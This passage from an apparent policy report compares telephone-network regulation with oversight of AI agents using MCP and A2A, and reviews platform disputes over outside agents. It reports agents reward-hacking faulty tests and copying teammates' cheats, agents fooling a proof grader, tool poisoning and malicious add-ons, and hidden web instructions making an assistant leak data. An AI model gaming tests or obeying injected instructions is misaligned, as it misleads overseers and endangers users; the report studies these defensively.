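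The ban works through the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC opened in 2021. Every carrier must file a description of what it does to prevent illegal calls and certify whether it signs calls. As the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains, a carrier may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the American network, even if the companies it deals with want to keep its business.

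The FCC used this power sparingly at first and then on a large scale. In December 2024 it told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should not be removed. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies that had appeared in tracebacks, and later that month the FCC (2025) announced the removal of more than 1,200 others. It removed this larger group for failing to keep their filings accurate, which doesn't prove that they carried fraudulent calls. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed another 14 and gave all other companies two days to begin blocking their calls.

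The two days begin only when the FCC has made its decision. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the FCC notified Belthrough of suspected illegal traffic in September 2025, issued an initial decision in February 2026 and ordered the company's removal in March. In the meantime, Belthrough kept transmitting suspected scam calls, some of which impersonated financial institutions. Removed companies need the FCC's approval to file again, but their owners may try to return through a new company. In July 2026, the FCC proposed further measures to keep them out.

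The regulator has also begun to restrict who can obtain numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports a November 2026 vote to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers, over both scam calls and espionage.

### How far the remedy has worked

In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls that TransNexus measured arrived with a signature, the highest share it has recorded. The share was 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The other 45.2% of calls in August 2026 arrived unsigned, more than five years after the legal deadline for signing.

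In the table above, C-level calls are about five times as likely to be robocalls as A-level calls. But there are about four times as many A-level calls as C-level ones, so on these figures roughly two fifths of the signed robocalls have an A, the best attestation. The ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

Other measurements are worse. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large companies. More than half of the calls had an A or B attestation. In another company's data for early 2025, the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, which nobody has a right to use, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. These figures come from companies that sell protection against robocalls and from organisations that want stricter rules,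 but they all indicate that carriers award the top level too readily.

It is harder to establish whether people receive fewer fraudulent calls as a result. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* reports 906,622 informal complaints from 2020 to 2024 and calls this a significant decrease. Complaints may also have fallen because people stopped complaining, or stopped answering calls from numbers they don't recognise. I would treat the complaints as weak evidence that the remedy works, and the misused attestations as stronger evidence of its main weakness, that callers pay the carriers that vouch for them.

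### The older networks

Signatures survive only on networks that use internet technology, because the messages that set up a call on older equipment have no place for them. A call that begins and ends on modern networks still loses its signature if it passes through older equipment along the way. TNS, another company in the business, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but that the share was considerably lower for smaller and rural carriers, many of which cannot easily afford to replace their equipment.

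Some of the gap comes from how carriers connect. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two associations that represent competitors of the largest companies, told the FCC that a lack of internet-based interconnection undermines call signing. A small carrier may have modern equipment and still lose the signatures on its calls because it has to hand them over through an old connection. The associations' members would benefit commercially from a right to better connections, but the technical point holds regardless, and more interoperability would improve oversight here.

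The FCC has proposed two remedies. The first, described in PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* (2025), would require carriers on older networks to upgrade or find another way to authenticate calls. The second would end, by December 31, 2028, the established companies' special duties to connect, in order to speed the move to internet technology. Cooley notes that the general duty to connect on reasonable terms would remain. The FCC also asked what rules, if any, should govern internet-based connections. If it adopts none, small carriers could lose their legal right to the older, poorer connections without gaining a right to internet-based ones.

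### Stolen numbers and outages

Portability also created a new kind of theft. A criminal poses as a customer, asks another carrier to take over her number, then receives the security codes her bank sends by text message. In 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile carriers to authenticate a customer securely before transferring her number and to notify her of the request. These checks make the short deadline for transfers harder to meet. The same trick would be more damaging with an agent, since a thief who obtained the joinery's memory would learn its suppliers, prices and habits at once, and the owner could not get that information back.

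Carriers must also report their own failures. In general, a telephone company must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could deprive users of 900,000 minutes of service in total, as when 30,000 people lose phone service for half an hour. The company must then file a fuller report within three days and a final one within 30. This threshold is easy to apply because people agree on what a dead line is. But a fraudulent call that connects doesn't count as an outage, and many agent failures would be more like that call than a dead line. Reporting duties for AI therefore need a different trigger, such as harm or a near miss.

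### How far the comparison holds

A ten-digit telephone number means the same thing to every carrier, and a test call shows within seconds whether the transfer worked. An agent's memory has no such fixed meaning. "Avoid the Antwerp supplier" might record an instruction from the joinery's owner, a guess by the old model after one late delivery, or a problem that ended last year. Permissions are harder to transfer because, as Majid found, an approval means different things in different products. A new provider could receive all of the old agent's files and still have an agent that behaves differently.

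A phone number also works with only one carrier at a time, so the old carrier stops receiving the customer's calls after a transfer. But an old provider can keep a copy of an agent's memory, so an owner who distrusts that provider may also want it to delete the copy.

But number portability was never meant to move a customer's call records. Investigators can still trace an old call after she changes carrier, because her former carrier has to answer their questions. The same could work for agents. If the joinery's former provider had to keep its session logs for a fixed period and produce them on request, an investigator could reconstruct a doubtful order even if the logs never moved. The owner would still need her own copy of the logs to set up and test a replacement.

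Traceback is probably the telephone rule that carries over best to AI agents. An agent's action may pass through a deployer, a runtime, a model provider and a merchant, and each holds part of the record, as carriers do with a call. A duty to answer traceback requests within 24 hours would let an investigator follow the action from one company to the next. It would also produce evidence whether or not the customer was locked in, much like the independent audits in Burnat and Davidson's model. But an agent's provider would have to disclose parts of a session that may contain its customer's private business, whereas a carrier need only say who handed it the call.

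Signed identity applies less readily to agents. A merchant could use a signed agent identifier to check which company vouches for a purchasing agent, but not whether the agent had understood its instructions. The joinery's duplicate order could still arrive with a valid signature. The experience with A-level attestations also suggests that providers would vouch too freely for paying customers unless somebody else checked and penalised them. Stricter checks can raise privacy objections. The FCC has proposed that carriers collect a physical address and a government identification number from every new or renewing customer, and Bode (2026) reports that 16 groups objected on those grounds.

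Removing a carrier from the database works because the carrier can reach the public only through other carriers, and the law forbids them to accept calls from a company that isn't listed. Agents don't face this barrier, since they can reach a merchant through an ordinary website without anyone checking a list. Large platforms could keep such a list for their own services, and cloud companies could refuse to run a banned provider's software, but neither measure would cover an agent on a private computer.

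Where a provider can be removed, portability reduces the harm to its innocent customers. Fourteen carriers lost their access in September 2026 at two days' notice. Any honest business customers they had could in principle have kept their numbers, since a simple transfer takes one business day, though a failing company may be slow to cooperate. If a regulator shut down the joinery's AI provider at two days' notice, the owner would lose eighteen months of memory with orders still in progress. Knowing this, the regulator might hesitate, particularly if thousands of other businesses were in the same position.

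A deadline for switching could reduce that problem, as long as it covers tasks that an outsider can check are done. The old provider could have one business day to revoke the agent's credentials, hand over a list of unfinished orders and deliver the logs in a documented format. A one-day deadline for handing over the agent's memory would be much harder to enforce, because the provider could deliver a file on time that no other agent could use.

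## The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent: what shared protocols let an overseer see

A developer who wanted a model to use a calendar once had to write her own connection between the two, and her logs recorded whatever she had thought to include. Two published protocols now standardize many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Developers use them mainly to save work, but the protocols also give anyone who oversees agents from several providers a common set of messages to record and, if necessary, block. Telephone investigators benefit from standard formats in a similar way, because they can follow a call from one carrier to the next.

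### How an agent reaches a tool

In MCP, the host is the application that contains the model, such as a desktop assistant. This section calls it the "app", because a deployer's own system for approving and recording actions could also be called a host. For each service it uses, the app creates a client that connects to exactly one server. The server offers tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or creating an event. It may run on the same computer as the app or belong to another company.

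The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should receive only the context it needs and shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The full history stays with the app, which also enforces the security rules and handles the user's consent.

The client learns what a server can do by requesting its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, so whoever writes a description can influence what the model does.

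The July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake and the sessions that linked a series of requests, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Any copy of a server can therefore answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. An overseer whose software grouped calls by session number needs another way to group them.

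### One calendar request

Suppose the joinery's owner types, "Book an hour on Thursday for the oak delivery." Her agent uses another company's calendar server, and the joinery sends all MCP traffic through its own checkpoint program, called a gateway. The tool names and times below are invented, but the messages follow the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization* (2026).

The app requests the list of tools without sending a credential. The server rejects the request, names the permission it requires (reading the calendar) and indicates which authorisation server can grant it. The app opens a browser window, where the owner logs in and agrees. The authorisation server issues a token, a digital pass that works only at this calendar server. The app repeats the request with the token and receives a list of two tools, "list events" and "create event".

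The model now calls "list events" for Thursday, finds 10 o'clock free in the workshop and calls "create event". The server refuses again, because the token covers only reading. The owner grants permission to write, and the app repeats the call with a new token. This time the server finds that the fitters have booked the van for 10 o'clock, so instead of a result it returns a question asking whether to book anyway. The app shows her the question, then resends the original call with her answer attached. The server creates the event and returns a confirmation, and the model tells her that the delivery is booked.

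| Stage | The app can log | The joinery's gateway can log | The calendar server can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Her words and the earlier conversation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refusal and grant of permission | What she agreed to | The refusal, but usually not the login in her browser | The refusal; the authorisation server has the grant |
| List of tools | Names and descriptions | The same | Who asked and what it returned |
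| Reading Thursday's events | The call, the result and any reasoning that the provider reveals | The call and the result | The call, the result and its own internal steps |
| Question about the clash | The question and how she answered it | The question and the answer | The question and the answer |
| "Your delivery is booked" | The model's words | Nothing | Nothing |

The model's provider also receives the calendar entries, because the model has to read them to choose a time. Only the app can record that the owner pressed the button herself. The gateway and the calendar server receive an answer marked "accept", which a carelessly written app could send without asking her.

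Sending the call again could duplicate an action that had already worked, as with the joinery's timber order. The newsletter TinyFish quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, which says that protection against a repeated call having a second effect "is not directly enforced by MCP". The people who build an ordering server have to add that protection.

### How one agent reaches another

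A2A covers cases where the other party is also an agent, and its owner may not want to reveal how it works. The timber merchant publishes an agent card at a standard web address. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the card's required contents, which include the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where others can reach it. The card can also describe how a caller should prove its identity.

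The joinery's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for oak on Thursday at 10. If the work takes time, the merchant's agent opens a task with its own number and status. It eventually returns an artifact, A2A's term for the task's output, which here is a delivery confirmation. A2A standardises these four objects, the card, message, task and artifact, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

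The merchant's agent might use MCP to check its own lorry calendar, or it might pass part of the job to a haulier's agent, and the joinery would see neither. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this "opaque execution" a principle, meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This lets the merchant keep its business secrets and change its model without telling every customer. But if the wrong timber arrives, the joinery's log will contain a request, some status changes and a confirmation, but not how the merchant's agent reached its decision.

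The joinery can also ask to cancel the task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes support for cancellation as optional. If the agent supports it, the caller should expect no more updates, so the joinery would still have to telephone to find out whether the lorry had left.

### Who looks after the protocols

In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *A2A Protocol*. The maintainers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17.

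Developers propose changes to MCP in public, and a group of maintainers decides on them. In its announcement of the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the project promised to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it. It also reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems download the same kit many times, so the figure indicates heavy use but not the number of users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete to sell AI services, all endorsed the release.

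The foundation maintains the protocol specifications but doesn't license the companies that use them. Anyone can run an MCP server or publish an agent card.

Official work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) covers how leading laboratories develop their models but does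 not cover messages between agents. For now, the companies that sell agents largely decide what an agent's messages must contain.

### One gateway for several providers

A deployer that used three providers' agents without a common protocol would need three monitoring systems, or one system with three translators. With MCP, tool calls arrive in the same form whichever model makes them. Since July, each request to a remote server must also include its method and the tool's name in its headers, the labels at the top of a web request, so a gateway can block "create order" and allow "list events" without reading the rest of the message.

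A rule about the size of an order also needs the amount, which is normally inside the message. The gateway can read the message, or the server's developers can have the amount copied into a header. Either way, the joinery could hold every order above €2,000 for approval and keep that rule when it replaced the model, with no gap in monitoring during the change.

Platforms benefit as well. Honeycomb, which sells software for diagnosing faults in computer systems, reports in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. It can count these queries because they come through an interface meant for agents.

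A single gateway shows what one deployer's agents asked for. To follow a request into other companies' systems, an investigator needs a way to match their logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for recording what software does. Its AI conventions set standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. MCP's July version also standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a number attached to one piece of work.

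The app creates the identifier, the client sends it with the call, and the server records it and passes it to any other service it uses. According to the Model Context Protocol project's (2026) description of the release candidate, compatible software can then show the whole chain as one tree. PPC Land, which covers advertising technology, describes the change as a way to follow a tool call across systems. An investigator looking into the joinery's duplicate timber order could search the app's log and the merchant's log for the identifier, instead of comparing times and guessing which entries belonged together.

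Each company still holds its own part of the trace. A server can drop the identifier, and the protocol imposes no duty like the 24-hour deadline for telephone traceback. The identifier therefore does little to speed up an investigation unless all the companies cooperate.

The gateway could also become another source of lock-in. Microsoft advertises a single MCP endpoint in its Foundry service that centralises tools, identity and monitoring. If the joinery rented both its gateway and its model from one company, the rules and logs might be as hard to move as the memory.

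### What the gateway's log leaves out

An MCP request must identify the client software, for example "my-app, version 1.0", but it doesn't have to identify the model. A merchant that receives a strange order can report the app and the time, but it can't tell from the request whether the app was running GPT-6.2 Astra or a much weaker model. A regulator who wanted to connect similar incidents would have to get the model's version from the deployer or the app's maker.

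The specification also says that there "should" always be a person who can refuse a tool call and that clients "should" log tool use for audit, but an app can comply fully with MCP without following either recommendation. The July release deprecated a feature that let servers send log messages to clients, so developers now have to rely on separate systems such as OpenTelemetry.

Approval records also need careful interpretation. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) gives the example of an app that relies on the labels servers attach to their tools. The app automatically approves a tool marked read-only and asks for confirmation when a tool can destroy something. Another app could use the same labels differently, so a shared protocol doesn't remove the differences that Majid found in what "approved" means.

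A larger gap is anything an agent does without MCP. It may type commands, click through a website or call a service directly. Some MCP servers also run on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the app there, so those messages never reach a gateway on the company's network. Waghmare and Sufi note that their own design for checking agents' actions has the same limit, because a caller with its own credentials for a supplier can bypass the checkpoint. The joinery would have to keep the supplier's password in the gateway and away from the agent, or its log would cover only the orders the agent sent through the gateway.

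The gateway also doesn't receive the model's reasoning. Many agent-monitoring systems use a second language model to read the first model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The reasoning can show why the model ordered from an unfamiliar supplier, for example whether it misread a price or obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. The gateway's record of the order would look the same in both cases.

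Written reasoning may be getting less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of frontier models before release and reports that many properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If reasoning becomes less trustworthy, a full record of actions becomes more valuable, but it doesn't replace what the reasoning used to reveal. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

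### Unsafe tools and add-ons

A common protocol makes it easy to connect new tools, including insecure or malicious ones. Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. An agent that obeys them may hand over private data or take an action its user never requested.

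A firm that connected ten servers chosen at random from that collection would have about a 43% chance of including at least one with signs of poisoning. Firms don't choose at random, and popular servers may be safer. An automated scan can also raise false alarms or miss flaws. The figures are from 2025, but the later changes to the protocol didn't repair existing servers.

The open-source agent OpenClaw has had a worse problem. It runs on many companies' models, although Anthropic limits its use with Claude. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, available from a public registry, ClawHub. *ClawHavoc* (Koi Security, 2026) examined 2,857 skills there and identified 341, about 12%, as malicious. All but six seemed to come from a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools and led users to install software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

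The share of malicious listings doesn't measure how many people were harmed, since some malicious skills may have had few users. But it does show that one group could fill a large part of an open registry with little effort. A malicious skill can harm users of any model, and no model provider can withdraw it. The registry's operators can remove it for new users, but copies already on people's computers remain. Neither Koi Security nor Hasan and colleagues compared these open collections with a closed store, so their figures don't show how much safety a closed store would add.

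An honest server can be dangerous too if it acts for many customers with powerful credentials of its own. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a shopping cart's number, which identifies the cart but doesn't prove that the agent may use it. If the server doesn't check ownership on every call, one customer's agent could reach another customer's cart.

Tools that may be harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. If one tool reads private files, another brings in text from strangers, and a third can send messages outside the company, together they give a stranger a way to get the files. An MCP server can't detect this combination because it can't see into other servers, but the app can, and so can a gateway that handles all the traffic. Several proposals to extend MCP would add labels that help an app recognise the combination.

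### Cheating that spreads between agents

Connected agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents working on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tamper with tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke those rules to pass the faulty test.

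When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was empty. He traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file but not the sentence.

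Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass, and 59 of the 172 who then saw a cheat in the file cheated themselves.

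Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see six neighbours' code, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably makes its neighbours more likely to cheat too, whether or not they see its code. The experiments that changed only the label or the file are stronger evidence.

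Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. When the cheat had already been accepted before the same message was sent, 82% copied it. In the large networks, cheating reached 30% without warnings and 12% with them. A note in the shared file, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

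The agents in these experiments shared files and chat messages in a test environment, and Vaid didn't test MCP or A2A. But both protocols can carry other agents' work into a model's context. A2A marks tasks as "completed", which means only that the other agent has finished. It would be worth testing whether a model treats "completed" as a sign of approval, as Vaid's agents seem to have treated "accepted".

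In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, at 70% against 32% for those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Both agents used the same model, so this wasn't a true change of provider, but it adds to the case from Choi and colleagues' experiments for giving a replacement agent a summary and leaving the full transcript with investigators.

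The choice of model mattered greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a deployer can't rely on brand alone. A mixed network might slow the spread of cheating, and interoperability would make one easier to build, but these experiments don't test that because the large networks all used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

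Cheating has also spread without a planted example. In a Google DeepMind experiment with about 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before one found a way to fool the automatic grader. tbreak reports that the trick spread through a shared library and helped get the other 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

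The strength of this effect outside experiments is uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The foundation cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Exposure may therefore have encouraged bad behaviour that had begun for other reasons.

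### Vetting, signatures and narrower permissions

A registry can check add-ons before listing them. After the discoveries on ClawHub, OpenClaw's maintainers began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that looks for malicious software. Scanning is better suited to recognising harmful programs than harmful instructions written in plain English. Under MCP's rules, apps must distrust a tool's labels unless they come from a trusted server, but the rules leave open who decides which servers to trust. A deployer can decide for itself by keeping a short list of permitted servers at the gateway. If a dominant platform keeps the list, it can remove malicious servers for everyone, but it can also exclude competitors and cite security as the reason.

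Digital signatures help with identity. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that this version lets a recipient verify the signature on an agent card. Signing is optional. With a signed card, the joinery could confirm that the merchant had published it and that nobody had altered it. As with signed telephone calls, a valid signature doesn't show that the sender is honest. It is mainly useful after something goes wrong, when a gateway can refuse everything that carries the same signature.

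Narrower permissions limit the damage even if a bad tool gets through. MCP's optional authorisation scheme ties each token to one server, and servers must reject tokens meant for any other. A thief who steals the token for a calendar server therefore can't use it to order timber through another server. The Agentic AI Foundation also advises server developers to separate reading from writing and to give the server access only to what its tools need.

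In practice, however, an agent's permissions tend to grow. If a server doesn't specify what a request needs, the client requests every permission in the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal but may not be. When an agent later needs another permission, its client requests it along with the old ones so that earlier tasks keep working. After eighteen months, the joinery's agent could still hold every permission it had ever needed, including those it needed for only an afternoon. Someone would have to review the permissions and remove the unneeded ones, and small firms seldom assign anyone to do this.

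Vaid suggests marking the results that agents share with each other as accepted only after they pass hidden tests, and making sure that an honest agent's warning reaches the team before then. A gateway could hold back shared results until a check was complete, but this would slow the work. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but this hasn't been tested.

None of these measures would catch an ordinary mistake within an agent's authority. If the joinery's agent orders pine instead of oak from a vetted server, with a valid signature and a token that permits orders up to €2,000, the gateway will let the order through. The log will help the owner work out what happened, but only if she or the merchant notices the mistake.

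## Amazon, Meta and Anthropic: refusing access to outside agents

The joinery's gateway and the merchant's signed agent card help only if the merchant is willing to deal with agents. A merchant could forbid outside agents, as some much larger companies have done. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents from its store. Meta excluded rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to power other developers' runtimes.

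All three companies said they were protecting their users or their systems, but all three also had money at stake, so their conduct is better evidence of their motives than their explanations are. A company was probably objecting to the stated fault if it would admit an outside agent once that fault was fixed, and probably objecting over money if it would admit the same agent unchanged for a fee.

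### Amazon and Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its optional Assistant can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests the pages from Amazon, so the visit looks to Amazon like one from a logged-in customer.

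SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that about a year before it sued, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed to use its store. Perplexity then declined to give the Assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon could have used that string to recognise and block the Assistant.

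Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI tool Comet was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so a customer who may shop on Amazon may send an agent to do it.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect and threw it out on August 4. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool, so the shopper rather than Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions,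 but the judges did not count this as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also worried about making criminals of ordinary people who use agents. Their narrow ruling doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, with support from a software trade association. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association's complaint that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court denied Amazon's request on September 10.

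Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. On September 21, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The ruling depended on what those servers do, so new facts about them could change the outcome. The block and the new complaint both rely on contract law, which the August ruling had left open. In late November the case was back in the district court, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

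### Shoppers' passwords and Amazon's advertising

Some of Amazon's objections concern real dangers to shoppers. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse keeps the credentials in secure storage and can use them without seeing them, but Amazon cannot check this from outside. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, also showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet's assistant hand over a user's private data.

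Amazon also stands to lose advertising revenue. An agent can skip the sponsored results that a person would see, and advertisers pay only for views by people. In its complaint, quoted by RetailWire, Amazon says it had to build new ways to detect automated traffic and exclude it from advertisers' bills. Amazon has its own shopping agents too. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Rufus, a chatbot for Amazon's store, and the "Buy for Me" agent. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to eliminate a competitor.

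Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves but also confine them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Under these terms, an agent that identified itself still could not order from a customer's account. Amazon's complaint about concealment is fair, but it doesn't explain why Amazon would also refuse agents that identify themselves. A rule meant only to protect passwords could make an exception for agents that handle them safely.

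Amazon could strengthen its case for refusing outside agents by publishing how often agent sessions lead to fraud, disputed orders or stolen accounts, compared with ordinary sessions. Its lawsuit needed much less evidence of harm, because the federal law requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon satisfied the district court on that point, but a company can lose $5,000 without any shopper losing anything.

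### Meta's exclusion of AI assistants from WhatsApp

Meta, which wants Muse to have access to Amazon, has kept other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message ChatGPT like any other contact. OpenAI, Microsoft and several startups offered assistants this way, through the interface that businesses use to message their customers. In October 2025, Meta changed the interface's terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants starting January 15, 2026. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

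Meta said that the assistants strained systems it had built for businesses to serve their customers, and that people could still reach the assistants through app stores and websites. Safety was not its main argument. Its pricing suggests another motive. WhatsApp charged businesses mainly for messages they initiated, such as marketing, and let them answer customers' messages for free, so an assistant that only answers questions could generate a lot of traffic and almost no income for Meta.

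The Italian competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It had warned in July 2025 that users could become locked in as the assistant learned from what they told it. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the case continued. Such an order, called an interim measure, is meant to prevent damage that a final decision might come too late to repair. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the terms. In February 2026 the European Commission, which was investigating the same conduct in the rest of the European Economic Area, told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too. The next month Meta offered to allow rival assistants on WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee per message.

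Meta's offer to admit the assistants for a fee is good evidence that it did not ban them to protect users, since a fee would not make a dangerous assistant safer. A fee can cover the cost of extra traffic, though, so the complaint about strain may have been partly true. A regulator would have to compare the fee with what it costs Meta to carry a message to find out how much of the complaint was justified. A high enough fee would exclude competitors as effectively as the original ban.

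### Anthropic's limits on third-party runtimes

Anthropic sells access to Claude mainly through fixed monthly subscriptions for individuals, which include Claude Code, and through an API that charges developers per token. A heavy user may get far more use from a subscription than from spending the same amount on the API. Makers of other runtimes therefore let people log in with their Claude subscriptions, and some made their software look like Claude Code to Anthropic's servers.

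Anthropic began blocking this imitation in January 2026. One of its engineers said the other runtimes produced unusual traffic without the usage data that Claude Code sends, which made it hard to diagnose users' problems. From April 4, Anthropic's subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw and similar tools. The company said it had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use the model, and that it had to manage limited capacity. People could still run OpenClaw with Claude if they paid separately. OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open-source software.

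The same agent could keep using the same model at a higher price, so Anthropic cannot have considered the combination too dangerous to allow. The missing usage data doesn't seem to be the deciding reason either, because API customers also use runtimes that Anthropic doesn't control. Capacity is a more convincing reason, because a company that sets a monthly price for people who work a few hours a day will lose money on agents that run all night.

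Anthropic's reason may be legitimate, but the price difference still ties customers to its runtime. In tests, Arjmandi found almost no difference in performance between vendors' runtimes and a neutral one, so a customer might choose the neutral one to keep logs and approvals on her own computer. If that means giving up a subscription discount, she pays extra for the setup that makes it easiest to inspect her agent and later change the model.

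### Why an agent would hide

A platform can monitor an outside agent reliably only if the agent identifies itself, but this also makes the agent easy to block. AI assistants on WhatsApp used registered business accounts under their own names, so Meta could exclude all of them by changing its terms. Perplexity knew before Comet's release that Amazon would refuse its agent, so it had little to gain from identifying the agent.

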